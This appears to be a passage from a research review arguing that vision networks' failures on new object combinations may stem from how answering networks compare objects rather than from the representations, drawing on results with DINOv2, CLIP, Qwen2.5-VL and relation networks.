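A network that represents objects and has a general way to compare them should handle new objects. If a network fails on new objects, the cause may be how it compares them rather than how it represents them.

On CLEVRTex, with five answering layers, DINOv2's accuracy on new combinations rose from 55.4% to 85.4% when the training pictures covered 80% of the combinations instead of 20%. DINOv2's weights were frozen, so its representation of any given picture was identical in both cases. The 30-point difference therefore came entirely from what the answering network had learned, and is not evidence about whether DINOv2 represents objects.

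Kapl and colleagues also gave an answering network the true properties of every object. It was nearly perfect on familiar combinations. On new ones, it scored almost 100% after training on 80% of the combinations but struggled to reach 80% accuracy after training on 20%. Even with perfect information about each object, the network therefore did much worse on new combinations than on familiar ones when it had trained on only 20% of them.

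Broad training can hide the lack of a very general representation, because a network that has learned from enough combinations may succeed without one. On several datasets, training on 16,000 pictures that covered 80% of the combinations worked about as well as training on 40,000 that covered 40%. Large encoders have an even greater advantage, since their pretraining may have included objects that the experimenters consider new. This may partly explain CLIP's success on unfamiliar same–different pictures. By contrast, the transformer that Lepori and colleagues trained from scratch needed extra training terms to learn their harder task.

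Test pictures can also be harder for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. In the CounterAnimals dataset, CLIP is 15.0 points less accurate on animals in unusual surroundings than on animals in typical ones. When Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds from both groups, a gap of 8.5 points remained. More than half of the original gap seems to come from something other than the background, such as animals that are harder to recognise.

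In vision-language models, some errors arise after the image encoding stage. Dev and colleagues blacked out everything that a question didn't mention, and Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy at judging whether an object was present rose from 78.7% to 81.9%. They then ran both versions of each picture through the encoder and replaced only the original's background vectors with those from the blacked-out version. Accuracy was 81.5%, so most of the interference seems to happen in the language model. The gain may be partly artificial, though, because an object detector chose what to keep. If it found no sign of the object in question, the picture would have been entirely black, which makes "no" an easy answer.

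These results make the relation network's failure on cyan squares harder to interpret. Its cells have wide windows, so they probably mixed the two shapes together. But even if each cell had perfectly recorded one shape, $g$ and $f$ could have memorised the only 11 matching pairs they had to learn from. The network given true object properties had about 38 kinds of object to learn from in its hardest test, and it still made many mistakes on new kinds.
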